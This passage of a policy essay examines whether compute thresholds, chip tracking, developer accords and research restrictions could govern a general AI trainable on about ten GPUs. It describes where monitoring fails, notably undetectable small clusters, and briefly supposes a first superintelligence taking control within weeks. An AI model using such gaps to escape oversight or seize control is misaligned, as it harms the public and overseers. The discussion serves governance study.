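The ratings are the judgement of Scher and colleagues, not the results of field trials. They list no method as useful for finding a single chip, and the reference run, with ten chips, falls between that and their 16-chip category. Of the two methods they rate best at 16 chips, mandatory reporting depends on owners being honest, while sting operations and black-market monitoring find only illegal sales and would miss a team that bought its chips from an ordinary dealer.

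### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty goes further than any law now in force. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval for those between 1e22 and 1e24. Any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

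On paper, the treaty covers the reference run, because 2e22 FLOP is twice the amount that requires approval. The team would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it would use. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit and decide whether to approve the run in writing. They could approve only methods on an official list, which wouldn't include a newly discovered algorithm. The treaty also requires approval for more than 1e22 FLOP of further training, so it would apply in much the same way to a team that added continual learning to an existing open-weight model.

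However, the hardware rules don't cover the run. Ten H100s are below the limit of 16, so the team could legally keep them in its own office without registering them. A law-abiding team would ask for permission and probably not get it, but the chip-tracking system would not detect a team that started without asking.

Scher and colleagues chose this limit knowing that people could pass 1e22 FLOP on unregistered chips. They calculated that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 1e22 but two years to reach the banned level of 1e24. They considered it more important to prevent much larger runs because models trained with 1e22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. They also expected a lower limit to be harder to enforce. They thought authorities could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips, and probably those of 10,000, but might find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100.

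This is a sensible compromise for language models built with today's methods. In the small-compute scenario, though, the dangerous system falls in the range that the compromise treats as fairly safe. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that methods other than deep learning would probably need far less computing and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". The treaty relies on restricting research to prevent that success.

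The treaty allows a quick response once officials know about a new algorithm. The head of its technical body could lower the cluster limit immediately for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk. The United States and China would have to agree to keep the lower limit after that. Finding the hardware would probably take much longer. The treaty gives governments 120 days from its start to locate and register every cluster above the limit, and a staged plan in the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s. Under the treaty's assumptions, which include faster chips than those behind the 58-day figure, ten H100s would finish the reference run in 23 days.

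### What a lower limit would require

Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit. Under that limit, the reference team would have to register its ten chips, but a team with eight could do the same training in 29 days. The table uses the treaty's assumptions about speed.

| Largest unregistered cluster | Time to complete the reference run on it | Who would have to register |
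|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 15 days | Groups with more chips than a well-funded university laboratory |
| 8 H100s | 29 days | Groups with more than one standard eight-chip server |
| 1 H100 | 234 days | Anyone with two H100s, or with a network of about 3 to 10 ordinary PCs |
| 0.32 of an H100 | 2 years | Anyone with an RTX 4090 |

The last row gives the limit that would protect against the reference run as well as the treaty now protects against a run of 1e24 FLOP. The reference run is 50 times smaller, so the limit would have to be 50 times lower, at 0.32 of an H100. One RTX 4090 is about a third of an H100 by the treaty's measure of speed, so it would be just over the limit.

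The treaty's duties would be very heavy for an individual. Governments would have to keep a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice and official approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. The treaty's plan for small clusters is to move the hardware to a monitored facility and let the owners use it remotely. A company might accept this, since many already rent computers in distant data centres. But under the same rules, a person might not be allowed to keep a gaming card at home, and would need permission from an international body to sell it used.

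Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say such monitoring would be morally undesirable anyway. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments might be able to enforce a limit of one H100 for new data-centre chips if they tracked each chip from the factory. The limit would lengthen the reference run to about eight months and do little about chips already sold.

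### What hardware limits could still restrict

Controls that failed to prevent the first general learner could still affect how many copies of it ran. At the reference run's rate of 2e13 FLOP/s per copy, ten H100s at 40% of full speed could run about 200 copies. Memory would probably reduce that number, because copies that learn separately each need their own storage. If a copy takes up 10 to 100 gigabytes, the range of Byrnes's estimates for what a person knows, the ten chips have room for only 8 to 80 copies.

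A million copies would need at least 50,000 H100s for the calculations alone, or 125,000 if each copy also needed 10 gigabytes of memory. Running 125,000 chips would draw nearly 90 megawatts before cooling. Satellites could find such a site, sales records would show who had supplied it, and a government could refuse to license the hardware or order the site to close. These measures would work only on copies gathered in large data centres. If the learner could run on a gaming PC and its creators published it, anyone who owned one could run a copy without buying anything new.

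Hardware limits would also restrict attempts to build a larger version. By the treaty's assumptions, repeating the training with 1,000 times as much computing, or 2e25 FLOP, would take 40 years on 16 H100s, compared with about 23 days on 10,000. Nobody knows how much a larger version would gain, but if the new algorithm improved with scale as language models have, the difference could be very important. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They think the realistic purpose of verification is to learn about the most advanced systems early enough to prepare defences.

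The number of chips also affects how quickly researchers can experiment, which could matter even before anyone had a working system. Ten H100s allow about six full-length reference runs a year, while 10,000 would allow about 6,000. If finding the algorithm took 300 failed full-length runs, a team limited to 16 chips would need about 30 years. If the project needed only the one or two full-length runs that Byrnes expects, the same limit would delay it by a few months at most.

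## How many groups could build it, and how fast would it spread?

Once one group has found the algorithm, others can skip the search. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch. He defines superintelligence as an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts these many actors with the usual picture of about five giant companies with enormous data centres.

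He doesn't show how he got the number, but the supply of hardware wouldn't rule it out. Thirty thousand groups with ten H100s each would need 300,000 chips, less than a tenth of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023. People who could get an unfamiliar method to work would probably be scarcer than chips, at least until someone published clean code and instructions.

### How quickly the method might mature

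Byrnes thinks the method could go from obscurity to superintelligence very quickly. He compares the obscure stage to that of probabilistic programming today. Probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, but most people ignore it. He guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to go from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence. The whole path, starting while the method still seems irrelevant, would take at most two calendar years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the research needed at millions of person-years.

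His main reason is that a system learning from scratch, without imitating human text, would have to master language and reasoning before anyone could use it for intellectual work. By then its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. They could quickly improve it with a larger network, faster chips and copies that pool what they learn.

Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress. The objection is that developers could use size, speed and copying earlier to make up for a mediocre system's weaknesses, so the world would see useful but limited versions first. Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck allowed impressive results but still held the method back after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. His not finding one is weak evidence about an algorithm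 nobody has seen. Combining the necessary abilities may be such a bottleneck, since each small learner built so far has some of them but nobody has put them together.

If Byrnes is right, the public may get no warning from an early product. He thinks developers will probably still be testing the system when it becomes superintelligent, and that a single training run could take it from unimpressive to superhuman. He allows that an early version might already be earning money in robotics. A start-up short of cash would also have a reason to sell whatever it had, so some warning is possible even on his timetable.

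*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by an engineer with a background in neuroscience and GPU programming, argues that a dramatically better design, and so a sudden leap in efficiency, is unlikely. Evolution tried a vast number of brain designs and reached similar solutions in separate lineages, and researchers have since rediscovered those solutions as neural networks. The essay estimates that human-level AI would take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP to train. Training it in 58 days would require 500 H100s at the low end and 50,000 at the high end. Many companies could rent 500 chips for two months, but very few could get 50,000.

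The same essay cites video games, where programmers such as John Carmack soon got the most out of each new generation of hardware. This counts against the idea that a much better algorithm has been within reach for decades. It doesn't rule out someone discovering one in the next few years, now that small groups can afford much larger experiments.

### What large and small developers would gain

A more efficient algorithm would help large developers as well as small teams. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest actors can go further. In 2017, for example, it cost more than $1,000 to train a network to label the photographs in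 a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, and anyone with $1,000 could train a more capable network.

Suppose a new algorithm makes training 1,000 times more efficient at every scale.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent with older methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Small team with ten H100s for 58 days | 2e22 | 2e25 |
| Start-up with 1,000 H100s for 58 days | 2e24 | 2e27 |
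| Frontier developer | 5e26 | 5e29 |

The small team can now do what previously took 2e25 FLOP, about the amount used to train GPT-4. The frontier developer still has 25,000 times as much compute as the team, so it would reach any new ability first. A 1,000-fold gain is therefore too small for the scenario Byrnes describes. The gain would have to exceed 25,000-fold for the small team to surpass what the frontier developer could do with older methods.

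The size of the gain also determines how long a large developer stays ahead. Suppose general AI would take 1e28 FLOP with older methods. After a 1,000-fold gain, the frontier developer could build it, but the small team would need a further 500-fold improvement, which would take roughly three to six years of steady progress. After a million-fold gain, both could build it as soon as they had the algorithm.

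Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to find new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Their basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. They then relax this assumption in ways that mostly favour large companies, which employ more researchers, keep discoveries to themselves and sometimes design their own chips. In the small-compute scenario, a university group that finds the algorithm reverses this advantage for a while, because even a company with 100,000 chips can't use the algorithm until it learns how it works.

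After that, the company could use 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed to complete the reference run in about eight minutes, or a run 1,000 times larger in about six days, if the chips could divide the work perfectly. The small team would need 19 months for a run ten times larger than the reference run. Real chips don't divide work perfectly, and the algorithm might be hard to spread across so many of them. In that case, the company could still run far more copies of the system, but it might not be able to train a much better one.

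### Diminishing returns

Having 25,000 times as much compute doesn't make a system 25,000 times as capable. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the advantage of large budgets over "meek" models, which are trained or run on a small budget, will eventually shrink.

They compare two developers who both begin by spending $1,000 on training a language model. One always spends $1,000, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware, which improves 1.4-fold a year, and from better algorithms, which improve 2.8-fold. A scaling law gives the error of each model:

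*L* = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155)

Here *C* is training compute after adjusting for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. The big spender's error falls faster at first, so the gap between the two developers grows for a little over three years. It then narrows because the big spender has little error left to remove while the other developer keeps improving.

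By the same formula, a run of 2e22 FLOP has an error about 0.30 higher than a run of 5e26 FLOP. After a 1,000-fold gain, the difference would be about 0.10. The large developer's advantage in error would shrink by two-thirds, even though its advantage in compute would be unchanged.

Models with nearly the same error can still differ greatly in ability. For instance, few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, so one model can predict text almost as well as another and be much worse at sums. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap in ability eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure with no maximum, the gap usually persists unless the score grows extremely slowly with compute.

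In chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so a larger computer adds almost nothing against people, though it can still decide a game against another chess program. Similarly, two companies could have AI systems that get nearly every short task right, while one system can work independently for much longer because it makes fewer mistakes at each step. Under current scaling laws, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

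Some dangerous abilities have a threshold beyond which further improvement may add little to the harm, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Fogelson and colleagues expect abilities of this kind to reach developers with small budgets eventually. The number of targets an attacker can hit, or the speed at which it adapts to a defender, has no such obvious limit, so large developers could keep an advantage in these abilities.

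All this rests on scaling laws for language models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap to models learning from a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. They are unsure whether the gap would narrow for systems that choose or produce their own training data, as Byrnes's learner would. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost about the same to use, the best had moved closer to the overall leaders by 2025, but among models of similar size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

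### Does a large developer's lead protect anyone?

Even if large developers stay ahead, other people benefit only if those developers use their lead to protect them. Pilz and colleagues think the developers could do this. The first company to discover a dangerous ability has some time to build defences before others catch up. Its models might find software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Even after the weaker models caught up, the company could run many more copies of its models than others could run of theirs.

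In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that the absolute capability of a careless actor's system matters more than how it compares with the leader's. A system as good at science as John von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic, even if a far more capable system existed elsewhere. Leaders might fail to coordinate, find defence much harder than attack, or not try. He compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He observed in 2023 that powerful institutions full of intelligent people had failed to ban it.

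Pilz and colleagues accept that a lead has limits. Even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Defensive systems might also need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which governments would have to authorise. If the leading systems are hard to control, relying on them for defence would also be dangerous. The disagreement is therefore partly about which threat matters most. A lead helps more against attacks on software than against a disease, because a company can distribute a software repair within hours, while even a quickly designed vaccine has to be tested and manufactured.

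The number of builders matters most if a single bad system can cause a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose each group that has the algorithm has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 0.06% with six groups and about 95% with 30,000. A risk that seems tolerable for one company could therefore be disastrous across tens of thousands. If safe systems could contain a dangerous one, more builders might instead add to the protection. Fogelson and colleagues describe both possibilities and do not decide which is right.

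Byrnes also thinks the first superintelligence could probably defeat or outbid every competitor if it chose to. Christiano has suggested that safe AI systems could reduce this risk by first using up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, such as insecure computers and unexploited ways to make money. Byrnes doubts this would work, because a much more capable system would find opportunities that earlier ones had missed. His forecast that 30,000 groups could build a superintelligence therefore matters mainly if the first one can't take control within weeks or doesn't do so.

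### Ideas, code and trained parameters

How soon other groups could follow depends on whether they obtain only the main idea, working code, or the trained parameters (weights).

| What a group obtains | What it still has to do | Possible time to a working system |
|---|---|---|
| The main idea | Write the code, run experiments and train | Months to years |
| Working code | Train on ten H100s | About two months |
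| Trained parameters | Find hardware to run them | Hours |

Ideas are the hardest to contain because people carry them in their heads. Pilz and colleagues report that leading companies have become secretive about their methods. For example, OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Improvements now spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks, or other researchers make the same discovery. Even a rumour that a learner had succeeded on ten chips would help competitors, since they would know such an algorithm existed and roughly what hardware it needed.

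A group that obtained working code could skip most of the guesswork. If the program is only tens of thousands of lines long, as Carmack thinks it may be, one employee could copy it in seconds. The recipients would still have to train the system, which would give governments about two months to act. To use that time, governments would have to know about the leak and find the recipients, which would be very hard.

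Trained parameters spread fastest. They might take up 10 to 100 gigabytes, based on Byrnes's estimates of what a person knows, and downloading them on a 100-megabit connection would take between 15 minutes and a little over two hours. A company that offers its system only over the internet can refuse a customer or add safeguards later, but it can't withdraw the parameters once they have been published or stolen. Each recipient's copy of a continual learner could also keep learning, so copies that started out identical might soon have very different skills.

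Open-weight language models give some idea of how fast AI capabilities spread today. Fogelson and colleagues report that open-weight developers have matched expensive proprietary models after a short delay, often less than a year. But some of these developers are large companies with their own data centres, so the delay is weak evidence of how soon a small team could train a comparable model. It shows how soon the public can download one.

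A small-compute learner could spread faster than this, because a group with the code would need only two months. It could also spread more slowly at first, because groups trying to reproduce a secret new algorithm might not know where to begin, whereas competing language-model developers all know how a Transformer works.

Secrecy could therefore delay other groups, but Byrnes thinks only by months at best. A deliberate slowdown would require one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for testing. A team of 15 could keep a secret more easily than a company of thousands, but it might lack good security and experience with dangerous systems. If the team did keep its work secret, nobody outside would know to prepare.

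Publishing the algorithm would let other researchers look for dangers and work on ways to control the system, but it would also make the algorithm available to everyone who could afford ten chips. Byrnes sees no good choice between publishing and secrecy, because broad preparation can't happen in secret and there would be no time for it after publication. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers share information about dangerous abilities with selected government bodies, which could start preparing without learning every detail of the method. This would help only if the team recognised what it had built and trusted an agency enough to share that information.

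### Agreements among large developers

Only six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to ensure that they don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord doesn't set a single testing method, and the government doesn't appoint a common auditor.

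These promises could help if one of the six found the new algorithm. An internal team might notice that a small experiment was learning unusually fast, and the board could demand more testing before anyone scaled it up. But the company would have to apply its controls to obscure research projects as well as its main models, because by Byrnes's account, the experiment might look irrelevant until a few weeks before it became dangerous.

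If a group that hasn't signed the accord found the algorithm, the accord would not cover the first system. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed, and neither have Keen Technologies, Ineffable Intelligence or any university. Inviting them to sign would help with the groups people already know about. But a team of five would struggle to set up an internal oversight team, hire an auditor and appoint an independent board committee. Most of the tens of thousands of groups in Byrnes's forecast also have no reason yet to think any agreement concerns them.

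Large developers have also promised to admit outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. Evaluators inside a company can see more than those who test a finished model, which would be valuable for a system that changes every day, but they would see only what happens at the companies that admit them.

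A promise to slow down is harder to keep than a promise to accept an audit, because slowing down can let competitors catch up. Pilz and colleagues discuss a proposal for leading developers to pause together when they encounter abilities that are too dangerous. They think a pause would probably work only while few actors can reach those abilities. If the leaders paused for two years while efficiency elsewhere improved threefold a year, a developer with a ninth of their compute could match the system at which they stopped by the end of the pause. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a hundredth of their compute would be enough.

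That calculation assumes steady progress, which gives the leaders some time even as their advantage shrinks. In the small-compute scenario, the team with the new algorithm might need no time to catch up. The leaders would then have to either keep their promise while an unknown group moved ahead or break it to regain control. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to delay their products might look like a cartel. Byrnes thinks governments should say publicly that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

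A pause could even encourage the search for a more efficient method. One of Byrnes's readers argued that limits on compute would push AI companies to look for better algorithms instead of training bigger models. Researchers could still do this under a limit on large runs or a promise that covered only frontier models. To prevent it, the companies would have to restrict small experiments too, including ones with no obvious connection to general AI. Outside evaluators would have difficulty checking this, and researchers who objected could leave and continue the work elsewhere on ten rented chips.

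## Could governments slow or monitor the research itself?

A government that can't locate a set of ten chips might try to stop anyone from discovering the algorithms that would produce general AI on them. It could limit the computing power available for experiments, or restrict the research directly and check that researchers comply.

### How much computing does an invention need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements to pre-training. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight language models whose developers described their methods in detail. The improvements include changes to the architecture, ways of preparing data and techniques for making many chips work together. For each one, Barnett added up the estimated compute for every model trained in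 the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was.

The Transformer shows how small these numbers can be. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Together, those chips were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The ten H100s in the reference run could do the same computing in under three hours.

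Barnett then asked how many of the 36 inventions researchers could have made under a cap on compute. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of roughly 1e21 total FLOP, the compute that trained GPT-2. Nine of the inventions needed almost no operations because they do the same mathematics faster, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

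Barnett concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real projects used more compute than he counted. But researchers working under a cap could have run fewer experiments or kept their chips running for longer. Among inventions that used a significant amount of compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware became cheaper. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical invention of this kind will take 1e24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A strict cap would then interfere with far more research, unless researchers use that much compute only because they have it.

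All 36 inventions improved neural networks that people already knew how to train, so we can't infer from them how many attempts would fail before someone found a different kind of learning algorithm, or how large the decisive experiment would be. The Transformer is the closest to a new paradigm. It took little compute to test, but its inventors at Google built on years of earlier work that Barnett didn't count.

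A better reason to doubt caps is that if the finished system takes only 2e22 FLOP to train, nobody needs a larger experiment to show that it works. A cap high enough not to restrict ordinary university laboratories would therefore also allow most of the search for the algorithm.

A limit on total operations would hinder the research more than a limit on chips. Under Barnett's example budget of 1e21 FLOP a month, the reference run would take 20 months. But to enforce such a budget, governments would have to move everyone to monitored cloud services or put secure counters into chips, and people would still own millions of older chips without counters.

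### Does scarcity make researchers more inventive?

Barnett thinks strong caps could plausibly shift researchers towards inventions that take less compute to develop and are most useful for small systems, which would make the caps less effective.

American export rules kept the H100 out of China, so DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, a version with slower connections between chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the training took 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse.

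The comparison doesn't show that scarcity caused the saving. Much of it came from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Researchers at Google, who had plenty of chips, had shown in 2017 that it could work in large language models. DeepSeek refined the design and added methods of its own, while Meta chose a simpler one that uses the whole model every time. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Scarcity may have made his engineers more careful but also kept them from making other discoveries.

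Sanderson and colleagues also tested which improvements researchers could find with little hardware. They distinguished compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They trained two small versions of GPT-2 and added different methods to each. The table gives the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much training the unmodified model needed to reach the same error. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

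| Method | Expected type | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both compute-independent methods plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

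The first two methods simplify attention, the step in which a Transformer relates the words in a text to each other. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, rotary position embeddings encode the order of the words, and FlashAttention arranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory.

The results support the claim that researchers with a few chips can still find useful improvements. They are much weaker evidence that those improvements work equally well at every scale, because the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were tiny by current standards.

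Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture of experts a 7- to 11-fold gain. They estimate that layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings each brought less than a twofold gain. The biggest improvements have therefore helped mainly in large runs, which is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings.

Scarce compute also limits how many ideas researchers can try. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a company with a large data centre can run many small experiments at once and automate much of the search. It may therefore find more of the compute-independent improvements too, even though a laboratory with less compute could have tested any one of them.

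The effect of a cap on the search for a new learning algorithm depends on what researchers lack. A strict cap delays them if they need more trials. But if they need an idea that hardly anyone is looking for, a ban on large language models could lead to its discovery sooner by pushing thousands of talented people to look elsewhere. DeepSeek's experience can't settle this, because the company was improving a known method in training runs far larger than the reference run.

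### The case for restricting research

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He gives his worst rating, "almost impossible", to a new paradigm that makes training thresholds obsolete. Governments might, with difficulty, regain control of chips they had lost track of, but they can't make researchers forget a method. Barnett adds that people may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it, so he wants governments to prepare early.

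He concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Ideally the restrictions would cover only work that increases general AI capabilities, so that people could keep developing safer and more specialised systems. He leaves the exact boundary to others.

MIRI's draft treaty shows why that boundary is hard to draw. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly because a treaty that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop something else and race ahead with it. They admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers. The treaty's emergency power to lower the cluster limit also allows changes to the boundaries of restricted research. This would help only if officials had heard of a dangerous line of research and recognised the danger.

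Neuroscience would be especially awkward to regulate. Byrnes thinks that once people understand the cortex's algorithm in outline, the roughly 100,000 existing papers on the brain will help them fill in the details. A rule meant to prevent this would have to restrict some basic research on how the cortex learns, and that research might also help doctors understand epilepsy or dementia. Exempting neuroscience would leave open the route that Byrnes considers most likely.

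### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways for governments to check that research restrictions are working. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources. He expects the last group to make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all.

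Companies would be the easiest to watch. Governments could station auditors inside them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could read a company's code and report new training methods without showing the rest to inspectors. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit results before publishing them, and work in secure rooms without their own phones or laptops. Scher acknowledges that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. That problem would be worst for an algorithm that looks irrelevant to general AI until shortly before it works.

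Scher trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most for finding hidden projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Other methods include international search warrants and sting operations that catch people willing to join an illegal project or rent chips to one.

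A large secret project has hundreds of insiders who could report it. A team of five who all believe in the work has very few potential informants, and a researcher working alone has none. A search could still find evidence, because researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments, but investigators would need a reason to suspect someone. Even with a reason, they might not search. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

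Searching for the hardware would work no better. Scher considers clusters of up to about eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and half of the inventions in Barnett's 2025 study were made with clusters of that size.

Governments could instead monitor the researchers. Barnett suggests regularly interviewing them about their work, and considers it an advantage that few people can advance the most capable models. Estimates of how many range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable.

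Suppose an inspector works 200 days a year and interviews each researcher twice a year, spending two working days on each interview. Interviewing 30,000 researchers would then take 600 inspectors, which governments could easily afford, but interviewing 10 million people would take 200,000. The 30,000 would be people with a record of improving language models, but a neuroscientist or a self-taught programmer might be more likely to find a different algorithm.

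Interviewers would also have to work out who was lying. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists haven't established that these are reliable for screening. If ten of the 30,000 researchers were breaking the rules and a test was right 90% of the time, it would flag nine of them and about 3,000 innocent researchers. Scher would use such tests only to prompt further investigation, but the innocent researchers would still come under suspicion.

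*The Closing Window* acknowledges other weaknesses. Researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. Governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes, and a government without a secret AI programme would have trouble proving that it had none. Barnett notes that a state might be discovered if it secretly tried to recruit many leading researchers, but a small team wouldn't need to recruit them.

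A ban might slow research more by deterring people than by catching them. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to 1–10% of its former level, since most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. He calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a discovery that would have taken five years would take 50 to 500.

A single discovery may not follow that rule, because it can depend on one person who refuses to give up. Even Byrnes's highest estimate of the work needed to get from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence is 30 person-years, which a team of five could complete in six years. The people who carried on would also be those least willing to follow rules, and they could no longer openly ask other researchers whether their system was safe.

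In one of Scher's proposals, inspectors would review the training code on large, monitored clusters and look for methods they didn't recognise. This could be useful even after a small team had built a general continual learner. The team could run its learner on ten chips in its own office, but it couldn't openly rent 10,000 chips to build a bigger one.

### Toy models and public campaigns

Byrnes thinks governments have almost no chance of restricting the research that matters. In his view, the people who will bring about general AI are testing small experimental models and posting papers and code online. He argues that even if regulating this work would be a good idea, it is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

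His argument is strong against a ban on all such work, which would affect students and hobbyists around the world, but less convincing against narrower restrictions. Governments could attach conditions to research grants, or journals could agree to review certain papers before publication, without anyone policing all small models. These measures would miss independent researchers but might slow the spread of a dangerous result from a university.

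Byrnes also worries that campaigns against AI concentrate on language models. Researchers looking for an alternative can agree with the campaigners that language models are dangerous and present their own work as the solution. He says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to develop a more powerful paradigm already describes the work in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes most of them have sincerely convinced themselves, and expects them to convince regulators too.

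A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, replied that the group's message concerns increasing capabilities, whatever the method. That answers the complaint about the group's aims, but the laws that campaigners win may still be narrower than those aims. A law that uses training compute to define what it regulates would leave the researchers Byrnes describes free to continue, and might bring them new funding and colleagues.

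François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has argued that OpenAI delayed general AI by five to ten years. He says the success of its language models drew attention away from other approaches and led the big laboratories to stop publishing their research. If he is right, a halt that applied only to language models would remove an obstacle to those other approaches. But nobody has measured how much enthusiasm for language models has held them back, and that enthusiasm has also brought a great deal of money and talent into AI as a whole.

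### Encryption and the courts

The United States has tried to control an algorithm before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Posting code on the internet could count as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

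A panel of appeal judges ruled in his favour in 1999. They held that the source code was a form of scientific expression and that the licensing rules restrained speech before publication. They objected in particular that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that the whole process had no firm deadline and that no court reviewed the officials' decisions.

Byrnes cites this history as proof that such controls fail and that courts strike them down. The first point is largely right. PGP, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad. His supporters later printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages into computers overseas.

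The second point is too strong. The appeals court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 ruling. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent. A law with narrow definitions, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge might also answer the panel's objections.

A government could avoid part of the free speech problem by regulating experiments instead of publications. Countries already require approval for clinical trials and for work with dangerous viruses. Requiring a licence for certain kinds of AI training might be easier to defend in court than a ban on describing them. But a virus laboratory needs special equipment and safety measures that inspectors can look for, while the AI experiment would run on two ordinary servers.

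### Nuclear secrecy

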